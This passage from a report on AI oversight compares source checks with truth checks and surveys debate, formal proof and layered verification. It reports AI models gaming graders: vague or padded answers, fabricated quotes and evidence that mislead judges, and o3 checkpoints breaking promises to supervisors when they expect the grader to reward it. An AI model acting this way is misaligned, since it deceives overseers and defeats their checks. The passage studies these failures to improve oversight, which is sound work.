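| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the best accuracy results had the lowest preference rate. An overseer who looked only at the truth check would have chosen it, even though general statements that didn't answer the question had inflated its score. Adding the relevance reward to that version raised its preference rate to 51.8% but lowered the share of supported claims by about seven points, to 67.1%.

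The accuracy reward alone didn't make answers shorter here, perhaps because of the "+ 1" in the formula. An answer whose only claim is true scores just 1/2, while an answer with ten claims, all true, scores 10/11. The relevance figures come from judge models, with no human ratings.

Vague claims are less likely to fail a truth check, just as they are less likely to fail a provenance check, and this is harder to correct for. For *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), two annotators rated the level of detail in answers without considering whether they were true. Answers from the models trained for factuality were vaguer overall than those from the baseline models. The study points out that this isn't necessarily bad. If a model has learned only the season of someone's birthday, it should say "sometime in autumn". The vague answer is gaming only if the model could have given the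 date, which a truth check can't show.

One countermeasure is to train a model to leave out only as much as accuracy requires. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) lets the user set the share of facts that must be correct. Its training examples remove the fewest low-confidence details needed to reach each level. At the strictest level, 23.6% of the trained model's answers contained only verified facts, compared with none from the other methods tested. The trained model also gave more information than those methods at the same level of accuracy.

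Rewarding completeness alone causes the opposite problem. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) found that models rewarded for covering the points in a scoring guide wrote longer answers with more unnecessary or false content. On one set of medical questions, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in 10.6% of comparisons. When the reward also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, the figure rose to 68.0%.

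### Persuading the judge

A person or a judge model may mistake a convincing answer for a correct one, and training on such verdicts rewards a model for being convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings or on predictions of those ratings.) One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, while another wrote programs. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

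Training the model made evaluators approve more of its outputs, but barely increased the share that were correct. Wen and colleagues also measured how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs, using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. They call this the false positive rate, and the wrong outputs that evaluators accepted are misses in this report's terms.

| Task | Reward during training | Rise in approval | Misses before | Misses after |
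|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted votes from a chatbot comparison site | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | Predicted human verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Models invented evidence before training too, but after training the invented evidence was more believable and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. Their programs became harder to read, and incorrect programs could still pass all the tests that evaluators wrote.

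The later re-examination *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. It found that the software had cut the passages very short. GPT-4o rated what remained as insufficient to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model was never given the passages. The answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only favour arguments that sounded right.

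The replicators then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not rerun the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately left out the information because real evaluators often lack the time to read long sources. The original study is therefore weak evidence about training in general, but somewhat better evidence about training under a judge who can't see the relevant material.

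Newer experiments with judge models avoid some of these problems. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) includes a problem in which Randy drew five pictures, Peter drew three more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. A model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a larger model, accepted the answer.

The small model's accuracy stayed flat when it was rewarded according to the judge's verdicts, but rose by 5.4 percentage points in 150 training steps (interval 1.3 to 9.6) when it was rewarded according to the correct answers. An even smaller model showed no clear improvement with either reward, so a flat result doesn't always mean that the judge is at fault.

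A judge that reasons before giving its verdict may be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe reward hacking with judges that didn't reason. Models trained with reasoning judges also improved according to a separate, stronger judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then suddenly faster. These models may have learned to write better answers, but the stronger judge was also a language model, so they may instead have found a style that both judges score highly.

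Overseers can also limit what a model may use as evidence. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models almost entirely for changing a listener's beliefs, which substantially increased several kinds of misaligned persuasion. The models had to choose their evidence from a fixed set, so fabrications were easier to spot.

### Learning what the grader believes

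A model can game a truth check without persuading the grader if it can predict what the grader will accept. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines "reward-seeking" as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions.

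To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The measure of reward-seeking is:

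P(breaks promise | grader rewards completion) − P(breaks promise | grader rewards honesty)

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time in the first condition and 24% in the second, a gap of 16 points. For a late checkpoint the rates were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

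Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints were simply more easily influenced by documents of any kind, using harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more often when these conflicted with someone else's. The results changed much less when the conflicts were between users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law. This suggests the increase was mostly specific to the grader, though it was weak or uncertain on some of the tests. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, the rates don't describe the released o3.

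These experiments concerned promises and coding style, not factual claims, but they matter for truth checks because answer keys contain errors. On the benchmark that still gave China as the most populous country, a model that aims for the truth answers "India" and loses a point, while a reward-seeking model that knows the key is out of date answers "China" and gains one. The two models give the same answer whenever the key is right, so their scores differ only when it is wrong, and then the reward-seeking model scores higher.

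Correcting the answer key helps only with errors that somebody has found. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on more cases where that goal conflicts with the intended one. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may fail, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgement will still earn full reward. Their test is one way to detect the problem, but it requires permission to retrain the model, and some models recognised similar tests. In one case, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

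### What can a later audit detect?

Suppose an auditor examines a model's answers months later, with more time and better sources than the original grader had.

| Kind of gaming | What a single answer shows | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | A wrong guess is a false claim, but a lucky one looks like knowledge | Asking the same question several times, or comparing errors with abstentions over many questions |
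| Saying little | Every claim is true | Comparing the answer with a fuller one |
| Persuading the judge | The error is in the text, but the argument around it is convincing | Redoing the calculation or checking the evidence independently |
| Predicting the grader | Nothing unusual if the grader was right, and an error that matches the grader's if it was wrong | Changing the model's beliefs about the grader and running it again |

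Guessing is the easiest of these methods to expose. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person, so an auditor could have spotted the guessing without knowing the correct date. An irrelevant answer like the one about Leon Wildes is also obvious to a reader, but readers will notice a missing fact only if they know it should be there.

Evaluators may miss a persuasive error even when they spend more time checking. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. A detector that uses a model's internal activity did little better than chance on these programs. The same detector was almost perfect on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code.

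Reward-seeking leaves the least evidence in the answers. An auditor with a better answer key would find the false claims, but couldn't tell whether the model had believed them or had copied the grader's mistake. The model's written reasoning sometimes shows which, as when the late o3 checkpoint discussed how its work would be graded before breaking its promise. But Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. To find such cases, an auditor would need access to the model or to records of its training, and outsiders rarely have either for commercial models.

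## Which check holds up better as AI systems outgrow their overseers?

Both checks get harder as AI systems come to know more than their overseers. In provenance checking, comparing one claim with one source stays easy, but fewer of the claims an overseer cares about will have a source that states them. Truth checking can in principle handle any claim, but it tends to take more work as claims get harder, unless a program, an experiment or the passage of time can settle them.

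### The case for checking sources

The main argument for provenance checks is that their difficulty hardly depends on how capable the author is. Suppose an AI system that knows more medicine than any doctor reports that a trial enrolled 412 patients, and cites the trial report. A clerk can open the report and look for the number. Software can do much of this work cheaply, and an auditor with a saved copy of the report can repeat the check years later without access to the model.

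However, the number of comparisons grows with the length of the report. Suppose a conclusion depends on 40 cited passages, and a judge model is right about each one 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it has a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of being right about all 40. It would have to be right about each passage 99.9% of the time to raise that chance to 96%.

The argument also assumes that the overseer can understand the passage. This is already doubtful for specialist papers, and it will become more doubtful if AI systems increasingly cite work that other AI systems have written.

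### The case for checking truth

An overseer usually wants a source because it is evidence that the claim is true, but some of the most valuable claims from a very capable system will have no source. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the researcher Sam Bowman gives the example of asking a model which molecules might treat a new disease. The model might combine existing knowledge better than any human could, but its answer would be of little use if nobody could rely on it. A provenance check could confirm the published chemistry behind the proposal, but not the proposal itself.

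Similarly, every citation in a long report may be sound even though the report gives too much weight to poor studies or leaves out good ones. An overseer can discover this only by judging the evidence as a whole.

Such judgements take a lot of computation. *VeRA* (2026), a paper on producing verified reasoning problems, compared two ways of judging 195 candidate answers to 58 problems. GPT-5.2 judging alone wrongly accepted an average of 24.7 answers per run. A system of debating models wrongly accepted 3.0, but it used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one, and it still rejected 21 of the 58 correct answers. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the debate from the effect of the extra calls.

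A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports that most oversight experiments record whether a judge rejected a flawed solution, but not whether the judge found the flaw. A judge who rejects a flawed solution for a mistaken reason may do worse on harder problems. To test for this, researchers need experts to mark the errors in long solutions, which takes a lot of time and money.

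### Four kinds of claim

These invented claims about a drug show where each check becomes difficult.

| Claim | Provenance check | Truth check |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded fact:** the 2024 trial enrolled 412 patients. | Find the number in the trial report. | Count the patients in the trial's own records. |
| **Synthesis:** taken together, the trials show that the drug prevents strokes. | Read every cited trial. | Look for uncited trials as well, judge the quality of each one and redo the analysis. |
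| **Forecast:** there is a 70% chance that the regulator will approve the drug by 2028. | Check the evidence behind the forecast, such as past approval rates. | Wait until 2028, and compare many such forecasts with what happened. |
| **New discovery:** a molecule that nobody has made would work better. | Check the published chemistry behind the idea. | Make the molecule and test it. |

For the recorded fact, checking provenance is nearly enough to establish truth. The trial report could contain a misprint, but few overseers would need to examine the hospital's records, and the number is no harder to find in the report when a more capable AI cites it.

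Both checks get harder for the synthesis. With 40 trials, the overseer has 40 reports to read and 780 pairs of trials that might conflict. Even a complete provenance check would not reveal a trial that the author left out. The truth check would, but it requires expert judgement, which can be unreliable. The specialists Huang and colleagues recruited judged only 61% of the hidden test claims correctly when working alone.

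Suppose an AI system forecasts a 70% chance that a regulator will approve a drug. A provenance check can immediately reveal whether the forecast was based on a misread approval rate, but no source can establish that the regulator will approve the drug. A truth check has to wait for the decision, and even then one outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was right. If the system makes ten independent forecasts of 70% and all the probabilities are right, there is still a 35% chance that six or fewer of the events will happen. With 100 forecasts, the chance that 60 or fewer will happen is only about 2%, so a result that low would be good evidence of overconfidence. The overseer needs a record of the forecasts and has to wait for the outcomes, but doesn't have to understand how the system made the forecasts.

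A laboratory can also measure whether the new molecule works without following the reasoning that led to it. The experiment may take an afternoon or, for a drug meant to prevent strokes, many years.

### Debate with verified quotes

Several experiments have tested whether judges can use quotations to reach true answers about things they don't know. Most of them use debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. The proposal assumes that defending a lie is harder than exposing one.

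Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, could read the story, but the judge could not. In each of three rounds, each debater wrote up to 150 words and could quote the story. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

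For comparison, some judges had no help, and others heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, which researchers call "consultancy".

| Help for the judge | Model judges: correct | Human judges: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The program performed a very narrow provenance check. It confirmed that the quoted words were in the story, and the judge had to decide whether they supported the answer. Khan and colleagues also ran versions in which the debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. Model judges were least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story. They were most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore made the judges less accurate, apparently because it gave the wrong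 side more room to mislead. The researchers kept the arguments in the main experiment because that is closer to how people would use such a system. They did not repeat this comparison with human judges.

Verified quotations can still mislead by omission. When human judges were wrong after hearing a single adviser, the most common reason was that they had failed to draw out the key quotations from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar finding from an earlier study, in which many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply the missing passage. Model judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was.

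The method had limits even on this favourable task. Model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite their instructions. In debates, human judges most often went wrong because the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations. Bowman describes an earlier version with human debaters, in which judges reached about 84% accuracy after months of practice but still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of questions.

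Short stories also make quotation unusually easy. Bowman points out that in a long enough debate, the debaters would quote the entire story, and the judge could read it. Khan and colleagues leave open whether the method would work when the evidence is spread over a scientific literature, or when a model relies on information from its training that it can't easily cite.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from AI systems that cited reference sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, which also cited sources, accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges who started with the right answer and then heard an adviser argue for the wrong one, only 49.3% kept the right answer, so citations didn't stop a one-sided adviser from changing people's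 minds. The study shows that adding an opponent helped, but it doesn't show whether the sources did, because both arrangements included them.

### Debate when there is nothing to quote

The judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment lacked only the story, but an overseer of a very able AI system may have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage. They take this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence for the judge rather than improving the judge's ability to check an answer.

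*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on expert-level questions that two stronger models had answered differently, with at least one of them right. After a standard debate, weaker models acting as judges chose the correct answer 49.2% of the time, about as often as random guessing between the two answers would.

The researchers then let the debaters look for the exact point on which they disagreed and change their minds. Accuracy rose to 62.1%. Their explanation can be written, in simplified form, as:

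judge's accuracy = P(both models end up right) + *q* × P(the models still disagree)

Here *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. In a standard debate the models always disagree, so the accuracy is *q*, which is about 50% if the judge can't follow the arguments. Suppose discussion leads both models to the right answer 50% of the time and to the wrong one 20% of the time, and they still disagree the other 30%. The same judge would then be right 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 65% of the time.

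But in this example the judge has become more accurate only by accepting what the models agree on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest and acknowledge that dishonest ones could defeat either method, so an overseer who can't make that assumption has gained little.

Elasky and colleagues found better results for problems in which the judge could test what a critic said. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. If the critic gives an input on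 which the program fails, for example, the judge can work through that case without understanding the whole program, much as a reader can check one quotation without reading the whole book. These two conditions are a promising explanation for when a critic helps, but the study covered only five pairings, so the explanation needs further testing.

A critic can also invent its evidence, but training with one can still help a judge stay accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge became less accurate during training because the solver learned to fool it. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The share of problems solved peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without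 one and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. The critic began to bluff; it "routinely fabricates direct quotes", and the weakened judge was easily swayed. Kenton and colleagues did not use a quotation check like the one in Khan and colleagues' experiment. A program that searched the problem and the solution for the quoted words would have exposed the fabricated quotes, however weak the judge was. It would not have caught the critic's other tactics, such as quibbling over the wording of a problem. Kenton and colleagues stress that they don't know whether their results apply to subjects without answers that a program can check.

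People and models can respond differently to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments. Human judges who heard the debates improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those who heard a single adviser did not improve. The gain is real but modest, since guessing would score 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. This is a problem for plans to save money by replacing human judges with models, because a result from one kind of judge may not hold for the other.

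### Checking an answer or deferring to it

An overseer may believe she is checking a system when she is mostly trusting it. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. This seemed to show that even a simple conversation could help people supervise a model that knew more than they did.

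In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages for questions they got right and 5.6 for those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This is the opposite of what we would expect if cross-examining the model had helped them. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

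This strategy can beat both partners without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model gets 70% right on every kind of question. Together they score 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 82%. But the person has caught none of the model's mistakes on the questions she couldn't answer. On harder questions, where she knows none of the answers, the pair does only as well as the model alone.

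The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened. People may have talked longer about harder questions, which they would have got wrong more often anyway. In the 2022 study's other task, participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read. Conversation length made no significant difference there. The strategy would have been of little use in that task, because participants rarely knew the answers themselves.

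Recchia and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which people had time to check an AI's answers. They gave 106 participants 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave their initial view, read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received research suggestions written by the model.

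Participants with suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without were right 74% of the time. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so the research added nothing to overall accuracy. On the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and even more confident after doing their own research. Their confidence rose less than it did for correct answers, so the research was of some use.

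Judging by participants' comments, one reason is that many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One who had found nothing against a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The model's suggestions were not much help either. For questions the model had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

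These results give reason for caution about both checks. A person who finds that several pages each support part of an answer may come to trust the whole answer, including the part that no page supports. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods, with non-experts and an old model, and their main experiment did not include a debate over several rounds. They recommend comparing any new method with simply accepting the model's answer, because many experiments assign the single adviser the wrong answer half the time, which makes it look worse than a real one.

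### Formal proof

In mathematics, checking that a claim is supported can come close to checking that it is true. An ordinary source may be wrong and so support a false claim. But a formal proof supports a theorem only if every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic assumptions, called axioms. Anyone who accepts the axioms therefore has to accept the theorem, even if they don't know or trust the author.

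The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof of this kind. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI model Claude and made it public on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that every point where this function equals zero, apart from a known set of "trivial" zeros, lies on the line where the real part is 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge published no paper, only a four-page note and source code in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The code has 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping.

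The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions and how they confirmed each one:

1. **The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis.** Experts in Lean and number theory had read it closely.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
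3. **The code proves that statement and not a different one.** Two independent programs compared them.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Programs can confirm the last three conditions, and outsiders can repeat the checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported the first results on the day of the release. All 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model helped to find the proof. The verdict doesn't rest on Claude's opinion, though, because it came from checking programs that anyone can run.

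Lean uses a small program called the kernel to check each step of a proof, and a bug in the kernel could let an invalid proof through. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked, but he responded to the worry by building a checker that is itself formally verified, which the community used on Alpöge's proof. Using several checkers also helps, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others.

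Bowman points out that debate can't help if even the simplest correct argument is too complex for any human judge, because the judge has to understand the winning side. Formal proof avoids this limit because Lean checks the proof mechanically, so nobody has to understand 17 million lines of Lean to know that the proof is valid.

Somebody still has to understand the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* emphasises that no machine can check whether the twenty or so lines that state the theorems mean what mathematicians intend. If somebody had carelessly written that every zero with real part 1/2 has real part 1/2, the proof would be trivial and every checker would accept it.

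There is good reason to trust the statement about the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal version for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so it is unlikely that anyone adjusted the wording to suit the proof. Alpöge's release also proves similar theorems about related functions, called Dirichlet L-functions, but the wording of those statements was new. Artificial Wasteland shows that changing one symbol would make two of them false. Both use a strict inequality to exclude points whose real part is exactly 0, and some of the functions have zeros at some of those points.

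Human readers therefore had to judge about twenty lines, and programs could check the other 17 million. This is the most favourable division of labour of the examples so far. It should hold as AI systems become more capable, because a longer or cleverer proof doesn't make the statement being proved harder to read.

Most claims can't be treated this way, because people can't state them precisely enough or derive them from agreed axioms. "The drug is safe" leaves open which side effects matter and how much risk is acceptable. Software comes closer, since a formal proof can show that a program meets its written specification, but someone still has to decide whether the specification describes what the program's users need. Claims about the world also depend on observations. A proof could establish that an estimate of the drug's benefit follows from the trial data, but not that the hospitals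 recorded every stroke.

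## How can the two checks be combined?

A program can look up a reference in seconds, while an expert may need hours to judge a single claim. An overseer who wants both checks can therefore arrange them in layers, with the cheapest first:

1. **Mechanical check:** a program tests whether each source exists, whether each quotation appears in it word for word, and whether the arithmetic is right.
2. **Support check:** a judge model or a person reads the source and decides whether it supports the claim.
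3. **Search for contrary evidence:** a separate search looks for evidence against the claim in sources that the author didn't choose.
4. **Expert:** a specialist decides whatever is still open.

### One paragraph through all the layers

Suppose a chatbot writes this about the museum and cites the museum's annual report:

> The museum calls 2025 "our busiest year since opening". Visits rose by 25% in a year, from 320,000 to 400,000. Free entry for children, which began in January, brought in the extra visitors.

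In this invented case, the paragraph contains a quotation, a calculated figure and an inference. All three are faulty, and a different layer exposes each fault.

| Layer | Quotation | Calculated figure | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check | The words aren't in the report, which has "our busiest year since 2019". | The arithmetic is right. | There is nothing to test. |
| Support check | The passage confirms the misquotation. | 320,000 is the figure for 2023. The 2024 figure is 360,000, so visits rose by 11%. | The report gives the date when free entry began but no reason for the rise. |
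| Search for contrary evidence | Nothing new turns up. | Nobody has corrected the figures since. | The city's other large museum was closed for most of 2025. |
| Expert | Not needed | Not needed | Ticket records show only 5,000 more children among the 40,000 extra visits, so free entry explains only part of the rise. |

The annual report doesn't explain the rise in visits, but free entry could still have caused it, so the overseer should label the sentence as an inference and pass it on. A claim that passes the support check should still go through the search, since the museum might have corrected its figures after publishing the report. If an overseer can't search for every claim, she can choose the ones that would do the most harm if wrong.

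The overseer also has to decide what to do when the checks disagree. Suppose the support check and the search each let through 30% of false claims and flag 10% of true ones, and their errors are independent. If the overseer accepts only claims that pass both, she lets through 9% of false claims and rejects 19% of true ones. If she rejects only claims that fail both, she lets through 51% of false claims and rejects 1% of true ones.

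She could instead accept claims that pass both checks, reject those that fail both, and send the rest to an expert. In a report with 270 true claims and 30 false ones, the expert would receive about 61 claims. She would still accept about three false claims. She would accept more if the same judge model ran both checks, because it would probably repeat some of its mistakes.

### DAVinCI: two stages with the same evidence

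Some systems already combine several checking steps. *Trust but Verify* (Rawte, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) presents DAVinCI, which has an attribution stage and a verification stage. The attribution stage selects a whole passage or a short extract as evidence for a claim. In the verification stage, a classifier labels the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.6, the program changes the label to "not enough information".

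The researchers tested four classifiers with and without DAVinCI on two sets of labeled claims. On 2,287 claims from FEVER, a dataset based on Wikipedia, accuracy rose from 36–42% to 42–48% with DAVinCI. On 1,535 claims about climate change, it rose from 58–65% to 60–66%. But the correct label for 65% of the climate claims was "not enough information", so giving every claim that label would have been about as accurate as the best version of DAVinCI.

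Short extracts are easier for a person to read but seem to leave out too much. In a separate comparison on FEVER, the best classifier was right 48% of the time with whole passages and 39% with extracts.

DAVinCI has two stages, but it doesn't combine a provenance check with an independent truth check. The datasets supplied the evidence, and the verification stage used what the attribution stage had selected. If the evidence were an outdated page, both stages would rely on it.

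### VeriTrail: finding where an error came in

A research agent may summarise hundreds of documents, then summarise the summaries, and write its answer from those. Comparing the answer with the original documents can reveal an error but not the step that introduced it. VeriTrail, a method from Microsoft Research, looks for that step. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, describe how it works backwards from the answer:

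1. The system that wrote the answer keeps every intermediate text and a record of which texts went into it.
2. VeriTrail splits the final answer into claims.
3. For each claim, a language model looks through the texts used to write the answer and selects relevant sentences by number. A program discards any number that doesn't belong to a real sentence, so the model can't invent evidence.
4. The model judges whether the evidence fully supports the claim.
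5. VeriTrail moves back to the texts behind that evidence and repeats the process. It stops when it reaches the original documents, or when the claim has failed a set number of times in a row.

If a summary supports a claim but the texts behind the summary don't, the model probably introduced the error when it wrote the summary. Microsoft's blog post on the VeriTrail method gives an example of an error introduced later. The final answer stated that problems with repairing electric-car batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. The text one step earlier stated only that such problems "may also contribute". The claim failed the check against this text and against the text one step before it, so VeriTrail placed the error in the final answer.

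Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. The table compares it with three simpler methods. The false alarms and misses are errors about whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true.

| Method | Books: false alarms | Books: misses | News: false alarms | News: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
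| VeriTrail, stopping after one failure | 17% | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three failures in a row | 4% | 29% | 3% | 44% |
| GPT-4o with the 15 most similar passages | 17% | 30% | 10% | 43% |
| MiniCheck-7B, reading large sections | 22% | 40% | 5% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, reading all or most of the text | 1% | 82% | 6% | 71% |

VeriTrail users can choose which kind of mistake to reduce. Stopping after one failure catches most unsupported claims but flags many supported ones, while waiting for three failures flags fewer supported claims but misses more unsupported ones. Giving a model the whole text at once worked badly, since GPT-4.1 Mini passed most of the unsupported claims. All these models are now old, so newer ones might narrow the gap between this method and VeriTrail.

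VeriTrail treats the original documents as correct, so it checks provenance thoroughly but does not check truth. Its trail shows only how the answer may have come from the documents, because a model could have written a sentence from memory even though a summary contained the same fact. The method also needs the intermediate texts, which users of a commercial agent may not have.

### Rewarding correct answers, good citations and abstention

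Training can combine the checks as well. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent with a reward for correct answers, sufficient citations and well-judged abstention. (This is not the team behind CoVer.) A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The basic reward for abstaining depends on the question:

1 − *p*^*γ*

Here *p* is how often the model answered the question correctly before this training, with a minimum of 0.05. The "courage" factor *γ* ranges from 0 to 1, and lower values favour answering over abstaining. With *γ* = 1, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points for answering and gets 0.7 for abstaining, so it should abstain. With *γ* = 0.2, it gets only 0.21 for abstaining, so it should answer. Lowering *γ* from 1 to 0.2 moves the break-even point from a 50% chance of being right to about 25%. The program also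 lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than expected and raises it when the model abstains less.

For citations, a judge model receives the correct answer and a list of the facts needed to reach it. It scores how well the cited documents cover those facts and gives a penalty for irrelevant documents, so the agent can't gain by citing everything it found. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and the program ranks them by:

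2 × correctness or abstention + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

Each part measures how far an attempt is above or below the average of the 16 attempts. Coverage has the largest weight, so an attempt can earn credit for finding the right documents even if its answer is wrong.

The researchers further trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had already learned from a stronger model's searches. They tested it on three sets of questions that require facts from several documents. The table gives the average results per 100 questions.

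| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 1 | 44 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 49 | 24 | 27 |
| Adjusted to the question, *γ* = 0.2 | 53 | 19 | 28 |

The adjusted reward removed about 16 wrong answers and about two correct ones. The fixed reward removed about as many wrong answers but more correct ones. Without preparatory training, a fixed reward of only 0.05 made the model abstain on 99.9% of questions.

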